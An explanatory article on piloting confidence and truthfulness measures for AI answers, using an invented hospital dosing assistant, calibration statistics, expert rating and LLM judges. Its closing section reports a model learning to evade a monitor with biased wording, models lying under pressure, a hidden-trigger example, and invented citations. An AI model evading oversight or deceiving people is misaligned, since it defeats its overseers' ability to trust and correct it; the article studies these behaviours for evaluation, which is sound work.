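# Pilot Validation of Calibration and Truthfulness Measures for AI Outputs

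## What does a pilot of a calibration or truthfulness measure test?

Large language models, which are AI systems that generate text in response to questions or instructions, produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones. To help readers tell them apart, researchers and developers score the answers. A confidence score is a number meant to express how likely an answer is to be correct. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and the observed share of correct answers. For example, about ninety of a hundred answers scored 0.9 should be correct. A truthfulness measure scores whether outputs are true, whether a source supports them, or whether they are consistent with what the model internally represents as true. A pilot study tries out one of these measures on a modest number of realistic cases before anyone relies on it in medicine, law or other work where mistakes can cause serious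 harm.

A pilot tests the claim that the score attached to an AI system's answers can guide a decision. This claim is about a particular setting, a cut-off and something people will do differently. It is easy to confuse with two less specific questions, whether the system is accurate and how closely the score tracks that accuracy.

In an invented example, a hospital has an AI assistant that answers questions about drug doses and attaches a confidence score to each answer. Pharmacists check every answer in full, but would like to use answers scoring 0.90 or higher without a full check, which makes 0.90 the acceptance threshold. They cannot decide whether to do this from the assistant's overall accuracy alone, because it might be wrong as often above 0.90 as below. Good calibration on exam questions is not enough either, because questions on the wards are different and the score does not account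 for the harm of a wrong dose or the cost of a pharmacist's time.

### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

Suppose the invented hospital collects 1,000 answers and has pharmacists judge whether each one is correct. Suppose also, for now, that these reference judgements are all correct, though in practice some will be wrong.

| Invented dosing assistant | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Share correct |
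|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above 0.90 | 600 | 0.96 | 570 | 95% |
| Below 0.90 | 400 | 0.70 | 230 | 57.5% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 0.856 | 800 | 80% |

Three statistics appear in nearly every study of such scores, and all three require only a confidence score and a correct-or-incorrect verdict for each answer. Giving every answer the mean confidence of its group simplifies the arithmetic.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

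$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. With the two groups as bins, the invented assistant has an ECE of 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.96| + 0.4 × |0.575 − 0.70| = 0.006 + 0.050 = 0.056. Almost all of the error comes from answers below the threshold, where the assistant is overconfident by 12.5 percentage points. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Splitting a bin can raise ECE but never lower it, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a wide bin can cancel out.

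The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Above the threshold, the 570 correct answers contribute 0.04² each and the 30 incorrect ones 0.96² each, for a total of 28.56. Below it, the 230 correct answers contribute 0.30² each and the 170 incorrect ones 0.70² each, for a total of 104.00. Dividing the combined 132.56 by 1,000 answers gives a score of 0.133, where lower is better.

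AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well a score separates correct from incorrect answers, whatever its numerical values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

Pairing each of the 800 correct answers with each of the 200 incorrect ones gives 160,000 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 570 × 170 = 96,900 pairs, and the scores tie in 570 × 30 + 230 × 170 = 56,200. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (96,900 + 28,100) / 160,000, or 0.78. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

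Now replace the assistant's score with a constant. The answers stay the same, but every one of them carries a confidence of 0.80.

| Invented example, same 1,000 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.96 or 0.70 | 0.056 | 0.133 | 0.78 |
| Score of 0.80 on every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every answer 0.80 and 80% of the answers are correct, but it can't help pharmacists decide which answers to check. No answer reaches 0.90, so they still check all 1,000. If they lower the threshold to 0.80, all 200 errors go through. The uneven score has a worse ECE, but it puts 170 of the 200 errors among the answers pharmacists would check, leaving 30 among the 600 they would not. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a score is useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also point out in *Calibration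 as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that predicting the overall accuracy every time pushes ECE towards zero.

The Brier score distinguishes the two better because it combines calibration with discrimination. For the grouped data, it splits exactly into the error of the constant score (0.16000), plus a penalty for miscalibration (0.00631), minus a credit for separating the groups (0.03375), which gives 0.13256. However, the hospital cannot tell from the Brier score alone whether calibration or discrimination is poor.

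AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE, because it measures only how well the scores are ranked and not whether they are accurate. If the scores of 0.96 and 0.70 were changed to 0.60 and 0.10, AUROC would stay at 0.78, but no score would clear the threshold any more. Prescribers who read the score itself need it to be accurate. If pharmacists see only "check" or "no check", the hospital can correct for inaccurate scores by moving the threshold, as long as the ranking is good.

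None of the three statistics measures what happens after someone acts on the score. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model with a good calibration score can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it outputs. Similarly, a hospital that displays the score but changes nothing else can still make many avoidable errors.

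### Where confidence scores come from

A pilot also has to specify which score it is testing. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into those that use token probabilities, compare repeated outputs, examine the model's internal states, or ask the model to check itself. A buyer's access to the model limits which methods they can use. Examining internal states requires running the model on one's own machines, and using token probabilities requires a supplier who exposes them. Comparing repeated outputs or asking the model to check itself requires only the model's text.

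Token probabilities are the most direct signal. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a probability given the text so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This penalizes longer answers, so the usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 have a product of about 0.65 and a geometric mean of about 0.87. The resulting score reflects how likely the model is to produce that wording, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be correct.

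A token-probability score also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its correctness label fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring token probabilities. Across five open models and four question sets, the mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change also reversed whether token probabilities or the model's stated confidence had the lower ECE. A finding that token probabilities work is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the text before the answer, and a hospital that changes that text after its pilot is using a score the pilot did not test.

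Stated confidence is simpler because the prompt asks the model for a probability along with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some were deliberately unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Brier scores ran from 0.103 to 0.367, and five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always reporting 25% confidence.

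A Brier score above the 0.1875 baseline does not by itself show miscalibration, because a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. But a perfectly calibrated model cannot score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show miscalibration. The paper also reports that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because the two models have the same Brier score to three decimals. The study does establish that the reliability of stated confidence varies widely between models in current or recent use, so nobody should assume that their own model's stated confidence is reliable.

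The remaining family of signals looks at agreement between repeated samples. Ask the same question ten times with some randomness switched on; if the answers scatter, the model is probably guessing. For multiple-choice questions the score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Free text is harder, because the same answer can come in many wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping the samples by meaning. Two answers go into one cluster if each entails the other. The score is then the entropy over the clusters,

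$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of cluster $c$, which one can estimate by the share of samples in it. Ten samples with one meaning give 0. Five of one and five of another give 0.69. Their medical illustration is a model that, asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy reached a mean AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed on the raw wording.

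Semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors but not consistent ones. A model that has learned something false will repeat it every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that, on a test of common misconceptions, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58.

Simple agreement has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples, some of them from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. That model agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 77% of the recorded cases, and in 48% of those its majority answer was wrong. The runs came from a university course that did not log the exact model version, but a smaller rerun with a logged version, on 48 questions, again showed high agreement with only 48% accuracy. gpt-4.1 is now an old model, so the exact figure will not carry over, but the failure probably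 will in some form. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with and without a written chain of reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The models made fewer mistakes with reasoning, but those mistakes looked more like confident answers.

Althoubi's study also provides the best argument in this literature for testing decisions directly. Some of its signals discriminated very well; output length reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. Yet when the study used confidence to weight the votes among eight sampled answers, none of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple testing. Weighting rarely changed which answer won. Choosing among samples is a different decision from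 choosing which answers a pharmacist should check, so the negative result does not transfer to the invented hospital. But a good AUROC still does not show that anyone makes better decisions with the score.

### Truthfulness measures, and what they are true to

Confidence signals come from the model's own behaviour, while truthfulness measures usually compare the output with an outside reference, which varies between measures.

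The oldest approach is to ask questions with known answers. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, across 38 categories including health and law. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of them, and a human participant on 94%. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would have been perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative, and the same model's answers were both truthful and informative on only 21% of the questions. The known answers can also be wrong. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, rebuilt a popular question set partly to remove incorrect labels.

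A question set produces a score for the system as a whole. That score may help a hospital choose between assistants, but a pharmacist cannot use it to decide which individual answers to check. The pharmacist needs a measure that scores each answer.

Claim-by-claim checking does this. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, broke long answers into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and computed the share that a chosen source supports:

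$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

$A_y$ is the list of facts in answer $y$, and $C$ is the source, which was Wikipedia in their study. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the procedure in use today, which has the same structure. One model splits each sentence into claims, a search component fetches evidence for each claim, a verifier labels the claim as supported or not supported, and the labels are combined into an overall judgement.

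Two features of the formula matter for high-stakes use. It weights every fact equally, so if the invented dosing assistant made nine correct background statements and a tenfold error in the dose, its answer would score 0.9. It also ignores omissions, so leaving out the warning about kidney function would not lower the score.

Another kind of test checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief operationally, as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another. The test first puts the model under pressure, for instance by having it write something that a false statement would make easier. The model then answers neutral questions about the same fact three times. A language model acting as judge identifies the position each reply takes, so that the replies can be compared.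 The test records a lie if the statement made under pressure differs from the belief. It scores accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are out of date, but the distinction between accuracy and honesty still applies.

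An answer can be correct, supported by its source, or honest without being the other two. The hypothetical dosing assistant could give the right dose but cite a page about another drug, which makes the answer correct but unsupported. It could accurately repeat a hospital formulary that is two years out of date, so that the answer is supported but wrong. It could give the same wrong maximum dose however anyone asks, which is honest in the sense of the MASK test but still dangerous. It could also contradict its own mistaken belief to agree with an insistent doctor who is right, and its answer would then be correct but dishonest.

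*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), on AI tools for legal research, codes correctness and groundedness separately. One of its examples is an answer that correctly affirms a US constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. For health information, *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for this user and this action. For example, a real study of a drug in adults could support the claim made about that drug but be inadequate for deciding how to treat a child.

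One system can also score higher than another on one property and lower on a different one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models both on recalling facts from memory and on keeping to a document they had been given. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on recall, against 63.2% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 69.0% on keeping to the document, against 74.2%. A hospital that upgraded because of the recall result could get an assistant that follows the hospital's formulary less closely. The people designing a pilot therefore have to name the property their decision depends on. For the invented hospital, that property is correctness of the dose, and a score for source support is useful there only to the extent that it tracks correctness.

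### What a pilot is for

One modest aim of a pilot study is to test feasibility, meaning whether the hospital can run the evaluation at all. The pilot checks whether every answer arrives with a score. In one of Ding's comparisons, the researchers could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of 50 questions, and anyone computing an AUROC must first have a rule for the other eleven. The pilot also checks whether pharmacists can judge a few hundred answers in the time they have, whether they agree on what counts as correct, and whether the logs record the model version and the exact prompt. Such problems are common and easy to fix early.

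The pilot also aims to produce first estimates, with margins of uncertainty, of quantities that nobody at the hospital knows yet, such as the share of wrong answers, the share of answers above the threshold, and the error rate among those answers. The margins show how precise the estimates are and indicate how large a later study must be. In the invented example, the error rate above the threshold is based on only 30 wrong answers.

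The pilot also gives early evidence about the claim itself, though a bad result supports a stronger conclusion than a good one. If the score has an AUROC near 0.5 on the hospital's own questions, or if a fifth of the answers scored above 0.90 are wrong, the hospital can drop the plan or change the score after a few weeks' work. A good result only justifies going on to a proper test, perhaps with restricted use in the meantime.

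A full validation study is that proper test. Before it begins, its designers fix the system version, the method of computing the score, the threshold and the result that would count as success. They then collect new cases from all the places where people would use the score, in numbers large enough to exclude an unacceptable error rate with reasonable confidence. In a pilot, researchers may adjust these things along the way, because they are partly trying to find workable settings, but they cannot use the same data to confirm the settings they chose. If the invented hospital settled on 0.90 because it looked best among the 1,000 answers, then the 95% accuracy above the threshold is probably somewhat too high, and the hospital would need new cases to find out by how much.

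Developers mostly do not publish this kind of evidence with their models, though it would save work if they did. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards (documents describing a model at release) for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine reported results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none reported calibration. OpenAI had reported it for GPT-4, but they found that later releases did not continue the practice. They call their review an illustration rather than a complete survey and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Even a published figure would be a score on the developer's questions, computed by the developer's method. The invented hospital would still need to learn how often the assistant is wrong on questions from its own wards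 when its confidence is above 0.90.

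## Who decides which answers are correct?

To learn how often its assistant is wrong when its confidence is above 0.90, the hypothetical hospital needs a reference judgement on each answer from a source other than the assistant. Mistakes in these judgements can make a score look better or worse than it is. A pilot can get these judgements from five main sources.

| Source | What it can settle | Delay and cost | How it fails |
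|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Whether a predicted event happened | Days to years; cheap if the hospital already records it | Good advice can precede a bad outcome, and bad advice a good one |
| Record or authoritative document | Whether an answer matches a stated fact or rule | Minutes; low cost | The document may be out of date or not cover the case |
| One expert | Questions that need professional judgement | Minutes per answer; moderate cost | Nobody can separate the expert's errors and habits from the truth |
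| Adjudicated expert panel | The same questions, plus how far experts agree | Days to weeks; at least twice the cost of one expert | Experts can share a mistake |
| LLM judge checked against experts | Large numbers of answers of a kind it has already judged well | Seconds per answer; low cost after the expert check | It can share the assistant's blind spots or reward style |

A later outcome is the best reference for a prediction. If an assistant gives a patient a 90% chance of returning to hospital within thirty days, the hospital can check after thirty days whether the patient returned. Outcomes are much less useful for judging whether a dose was correct. Many patients who get somewhat too much of a drug come to no harm, and some who get the right amount react badly. Pharmacists also stop many wrong doses before patients receive them, so those answers have no outcome to check.

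Checking a document is quicker than asking an expert. The hospital formulary (its list of approved drugs and doses) gives a standard maximum dose in seconds, but it may be little help with a patient who has failing kidneys and takes two interacting drugs. That case needs an expert, and a small pilot can often afford only one. A second expert can then re-rate a sample, as in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026). Psychiatrists interviewed 101 cancer patients and rated 39 items, mostly symptoms, during the interviews. Another psychiatrist re-rated 30 of the cases without seeing the first ratings, and the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.911. If it had been 0.5, the researchers would have known not to rely on one person's ratings.

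### Cheaper substitutes for expert judgement

Expert time is scarce, so researchers increasingly use language models to judge answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 healthcare studies that used an LLM judge, including 7 from 2024 and 81 from 2025. Across the 13 studies whose agreement rates they compared, the judge and experts agreed on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%.

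These figures depend heavily on what the researchers compared. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) when validating medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts that the researchers had altered. The lower score is worrying for a pilot, which would use the judge mainly to find errors. Li and colleagues also describe judges that give higher scores to fluent or assertive writing, or that miss errors typical of their own model family. A hospital should therefore compare an LLM judge with experts on questions like its own, and include enough wrong answers to test whether the judge catches them.

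User satisfaction costs even less to measure, since it can be collected with a thumbs-up button. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of this measure at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel. Five physicians put 25 real clinical dilemmas to three AI systems (GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and the medical tool OpenEvidence) and rated the responses. They then rated responses to 25 new dilemmas without knowing which came from the same systems and which from a human researcher. Median satisfaction with the AI responses was 4 out of 5 in both stages.

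The researchers also found that 65% of the citations in o1's responses referred to works that did not exist, while OpenEvidence's responses contained no such citations. The physicians were no less satisfied with o1, and across the AI responses their satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with citation quality. A hospital that used such satisfaction ratings to decide which answers are correct would be testing whether the AI's confidence tracks how much doctors like an answer.

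The study is small, and several of its authors work for its sponsor. It also has no data on clinical accuracy, because the ethics board did not allow physicians to base care on the responses. But MedINT says in its press release of the same title (2026) that satisfaction did not correlate with factual accuracy. The paper supports only the narrower claim that physicians' ratings did not reflect whether references were invented. That is enough to rule out satisfaction as a reference standard for correctness, though satisfaction may still be worth recording for other reasons.

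### What counts as an error

The error rate depends on the definition of error, even when a competent checker has a document to check against. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, had a language model write clinical notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. They then measured the share of claims in the notes that were hallucinated, meaning unsupported by the conversation. An LLM judge that flagged everything not explicitly said found a mean rate of 35.2%. A second judge, which also accepted paraphrases and reasonable clinical inferences, found 9.1%, and human annotators found 10.4%.

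One patient said he took Zestril, and the note listed lisinopril, the generic name for the same drug. The first judge counted this as a hallucination. It also rejected a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease. The doctor had never named that diagnosis, but it fitted the patient's symptoms and six months of near-daily ibuprofen. The second judge accepted both the drug name and the diagnosis. Both judges flagged an invented family history of colorectal cancer, and a sulfonamide allergy in a patient who had reported only a penicillin allergy.

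Besides using a different definition, the second judge could look up medical terms and drug names, and it checked each claim against facts from the whole conversation, so better information may explain part of the drop. The second judge and the human annotators may also have flagged different claims, even though their averages were similar. The study comes from Augnito, a vendor with an interest in lower hallucination rates. Still, the examples make the literal definition hard to defend for clinical notes.

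A looser definition has its own difficulties. Vachhani and colleagues sort claims into direct statements, paraphrases and equivalent names, inferences, speculation without any basis, and contradictions, and they count only speculation and contradictions as hallucinations. Inference and speculation are hard to tell apart. In their sample conversation, the patient says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a 15 pack-year history, which would be right only if he smoked a pack a day. One clinician might call that routine shorthand and another an invented quantity. For the most dangerous details, the second judge followed a stricter rule and always counted a specific drug, dose, frequency or duration as hallucinated if it had no equivalent in the conversation. A dosing pilot needs a similar rule because its purpose is to catch plausible guesses at doses.

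### How to run an expert panel

The panel should first write down what counts as an incorrect answer, before anyone rates a real one. The hypothetical hospital might call an answer incorrect if following it would give a patient the wrong drug, dose, route or timing, or if it leaves out a warning that would change the prescription. It would then grade each error as minor if the patient would need no extra care, moderate if the patient would need monitoring or treatment, and severe if it could cause lasting harm or death. Without grades, a tenfold overdose and a slightly early second dose would count the same. The pharmacists should try the definition on a few dozen practice answers to find where they disagree, such as on how to round doses.

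For each of 30 patient cases in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026), two physicians listed the plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the tests needed, the final diagnosis, and whether the patient should go to hospital. A family physician with more than ten years' experience then checked the lists. The raters who used them had relatively little left to disagree about.

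Next, at least two experts should rate every answer independently, without seeing its confidence score. A pharmacist who knows that an answer scored 0.97 may check it less carefully and miss a mistake, which would make the score seem more reliable than it is. If the pilot compares several systems, the raters also should not know which system wrote each answer. Phrases such as "I am not certain" can still hint at the score, but removing them would change the answer.

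Blinding is less common than it should be. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people had rated model outputs. Only 41 reported that raters did not know whether a person or a model had written the text, and 80 gave no information about blinding. Researchers can test whether blinding worked. In an emergency-room study described by JMIR, a medical publisher, two doctors rated assessments of 76 cases without knowing whether physicians or an AI model had written them. According to Ynetnews, the doctors also had to guess the author, and one could not decide in 83.6% of cases and the other in 94.4%.

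### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Once the ratings are in, the team measures how far the raters agree. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when most answers are correct, because two people who marked nearly everything "correct" without reading it would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of answers on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater kept their own proportion of "correct" verdicts but assigned verdicts at random. Suppose two pharmacists at the invented hospital rate the same 100 answers, drawn from all 1,000.

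| Invented example | Pharmacist B: correct | Pharmacist B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist A: correct | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Pharmacist A: incorrect | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 88 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.88. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the answers. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63.

Now suppose that they rate 100 answers drawn only from those scoring 0.90 or higher. Each pharmacist marks five as incorrect, but only one of the nine answers marked incorrect is marked by both. They agree on 92 of the 100, which is better than before, but chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. The hospital's plan depends on the error rate in this group, and the overall kappa of 0.63 would have hidden how little the pharmacists agree about which of these answers are wrong. The hospital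 should calculate agreement separately above and below the threshold, and publish the four counts along with kappa, since kappa can change a lot when errors are this rare.

Real data show a milder form of the same effect, as in one study in the review by Li and colleagues, which reported 80% agreement between judge and experts but a kappa of 0.59. For graded errors, a weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily. With squared weights and four grades from "no error" to "severe", a disagreement between the two extremes counts nine times as much as one between neighbouring grades. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.931 for the final diagnosis and an ordinary kappa of 0.980 for the decision to send a patient to hospital. These values suggest how much a detailed scoring sheet can improve agreement.

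High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right. Two pharmacists who learned the same outdated rule will agree on the wrong answer. Adding raters doesn't necessarily help. *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* averaged scores from ten rheumatologists, but lists as a limitation that the results still depended on the panel's experience and its interpretation of guidelines.

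### Settling disagreements

A third expert usually resolves the cases on which the first two differ. In the study by Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues, the two raters gave different scores to 125 of 360 responses, but the third physician reviewed only the 18 with the largest gaps, 3 to 8 points on a 24-point scale. The researchers averaged the two scores for the rest. Averaging is reasonable on a long scale, where the difference between 17 and 18 points matters little. But a dose is judged either correct or incorrect, and those verdicts can't be usefully averaged, so the invented hospital has to adjudicate every disagreement. At the disagreement rate in the first example, 1,000 answers would need 2,000 ratings and about 120 adjudications. At three minutes each, that is 106 hours of pharmacists' time.

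The adjudicator should work without the confidence score as well, and should write down a reason for each decision so that the team can apply it consistently. The choice of cases also matters. Kim and colleagues sent their adjudicator only the cases where model and clinician disagreed about whether a symptom was clinically significant. The adjudicator did not know which model had produced a rating, but could see both ratings and the model's explanation. This suited their aim of studying the models' errors, but it would be a risky way to set reference judgements. A well-written explanation might sway the adjudicator, and nobody would review a case where clinician and model had made the same mistake. A pilot can reduce the second risk by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of cases where clinician and model agreed.

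### Questions with no single right answer

The adjudicator in the Korean study labelled a mismatch as ambiguous if the patient's words did not settle it. This happened for 39.1% of GPT-4o's 248 mismatches, 29.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 301 and 33.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 355. A second, independent review of 150 mismatches agreed well on which were ambiguous, with a kappa of 0.82. So for about a third of the apparent model errors, the evidence did not clearly favour either the clinician or the model.

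*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) studies what happens when researchers force a single label onto such items. It distinguishes forced-choice elicitation, in which each rater picks one label, from response-set elicitation, in which each rater picks every label that could reasonably apply. Researchers then combine the ratings for each item by keeping either only the winning labels (hard aggregation) or the proportions (soft aggregation).

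Suppose pharmacists are rating an answer about dosing. Half think "correct" is the only reasonable rating, 20% think "incorrect" is the only reasonable rating, and 30% think either is reasonable. If they have to pick one, the pharmacists who accept either rating choose at random.

| Elicitation | Aggregation | Value for "correct" | Value for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Hard: the most common label | 1 | 0 |
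| Forced choice | Soft: the share choosing each label | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Response set | Hard: every label that at least half the raters accept | 1 | 1 |
| Response set | Soft: the share accepting each label | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The forced-choice rows permanently lose information. A split of 65 to 35 would also arise if the pharmacists simply disagreed and none of them thought both labels were reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how raters choose, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same forced-choice result unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels seem right.

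This can lead a team to choose the wrong LLM judge. If a judge agreed completely with the pharmacists about which labels are reasonable, but always answered "incorrect" when it had to choose between two reasonable labels, its forced choices would split 50 to 50 while the pharmacists' split 65 to 35. A judge with different views could match the 65 to 35 split by luck and be chosen instead.

Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that standard forced-choice validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 8 models, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh at rating the toxicity of online comments. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's allow-or-suppress decisions were 30% less consistent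 with the human ones.

These percentages are extremes and rest partly on simulation. The human raters in the original datasets made only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They repeated the analysis for a range of assumptions. The problem may also be smaller for doses than for toxicity, which people define in many ways. But the models differed widely in how they resolved forced choices, and the remedy takes so little effort that the exact size of the effect hardly matters.

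The simplest remedy is a third label with a clear rule for using it. The invented hospital could use "no single right answer" when two current guidelines conflict, or when the question leaves out a fact that would change the dose. If a team can't write such a rule, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets and comparing the judge with the human raters by the mean squared difference between their soft values. A team that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both forced-choice ratings and response sets for about 100 items, which recovered most of the benefit in their experiments.

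The hospital must also decide in advance how these answers count. If the pharmacists moved 10 of the 30 wrong answers above 0.90 into the new category, the error rate there would fall from 5% to 3.3% even though the assistant had not changed. It is safest to report the rate both with and without these answers counted as errors.

### Labels for honesty and deception

A panel can judge whether a dose is wrong but not whether the assistant was lying. Some truthfulness measures aim to detect lies or deception, and these need a different kind of label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have good labels of this kind. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. To label an answer as deceptive in this sense,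 a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and the wording of the answer is rarely enough to establish either.

Smith and colleagues borrow a comparison from the study of animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks, and would stop if the bluff could not work. Language models can produce behaviour that fits either description. In one case, another team trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide what it was doing, or it might have picked up a habit that training happened to reward. Smith and colleagues think the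 habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that only further experiments could tell.

Role-play makes labelling harder. AI assistants have tended not to deceive by default, so researchers often obtain examples by placing the model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. If someone tells the invented dosing assistant to play a careless pharmacist in a training exercise and it gives a wrong dose, it may be following the instruction without any intention to mislead. Smith and colleagues raise this doubt about the MASK benchmark, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. MASK was designed mainly to measure how often a model lies, but other researchers have used it to test deception detectors, which requires every label to be correct.

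A prompt can also change what the model believes. Suppose the invented assistant normally gives the correct maximum dose for a drug, but repeats a figure twice as high from a prompt describing a new hospital protocol. A test that compares the two answers would record a lie. But if the model believed the protocol was real, its second answer was honest. Smith and colleagues report that some prompts appear to change a model's beliefs in this way.

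They consider five ways around these problems. The first is to look for statements that the model believes to be false. Researchers then don't have to establish the model's intent, but they still have to establish what it believes. The second is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, which they regard as sound for current models but possibly not for future ones. The third is to train a model to deceive, so that researchers know what they put in. Researchers may still not know whether the model deceives deliberately or just reacts to a trigger, for example by giving wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice.

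Researchers could instead collect examples of deception from ordinary use, which avoids artificial scenarios, but they would still have to work out what the model believed and intended. The last option is to develop a detector on simple cases and hope that it also works on complex ones. This approach has often worked in machine learning, but nobody can check that it has worked here without complex cases that already have reliable labels. Smith and colleagues conclude that all five options are worth pursuing but are probably not enough on their own.

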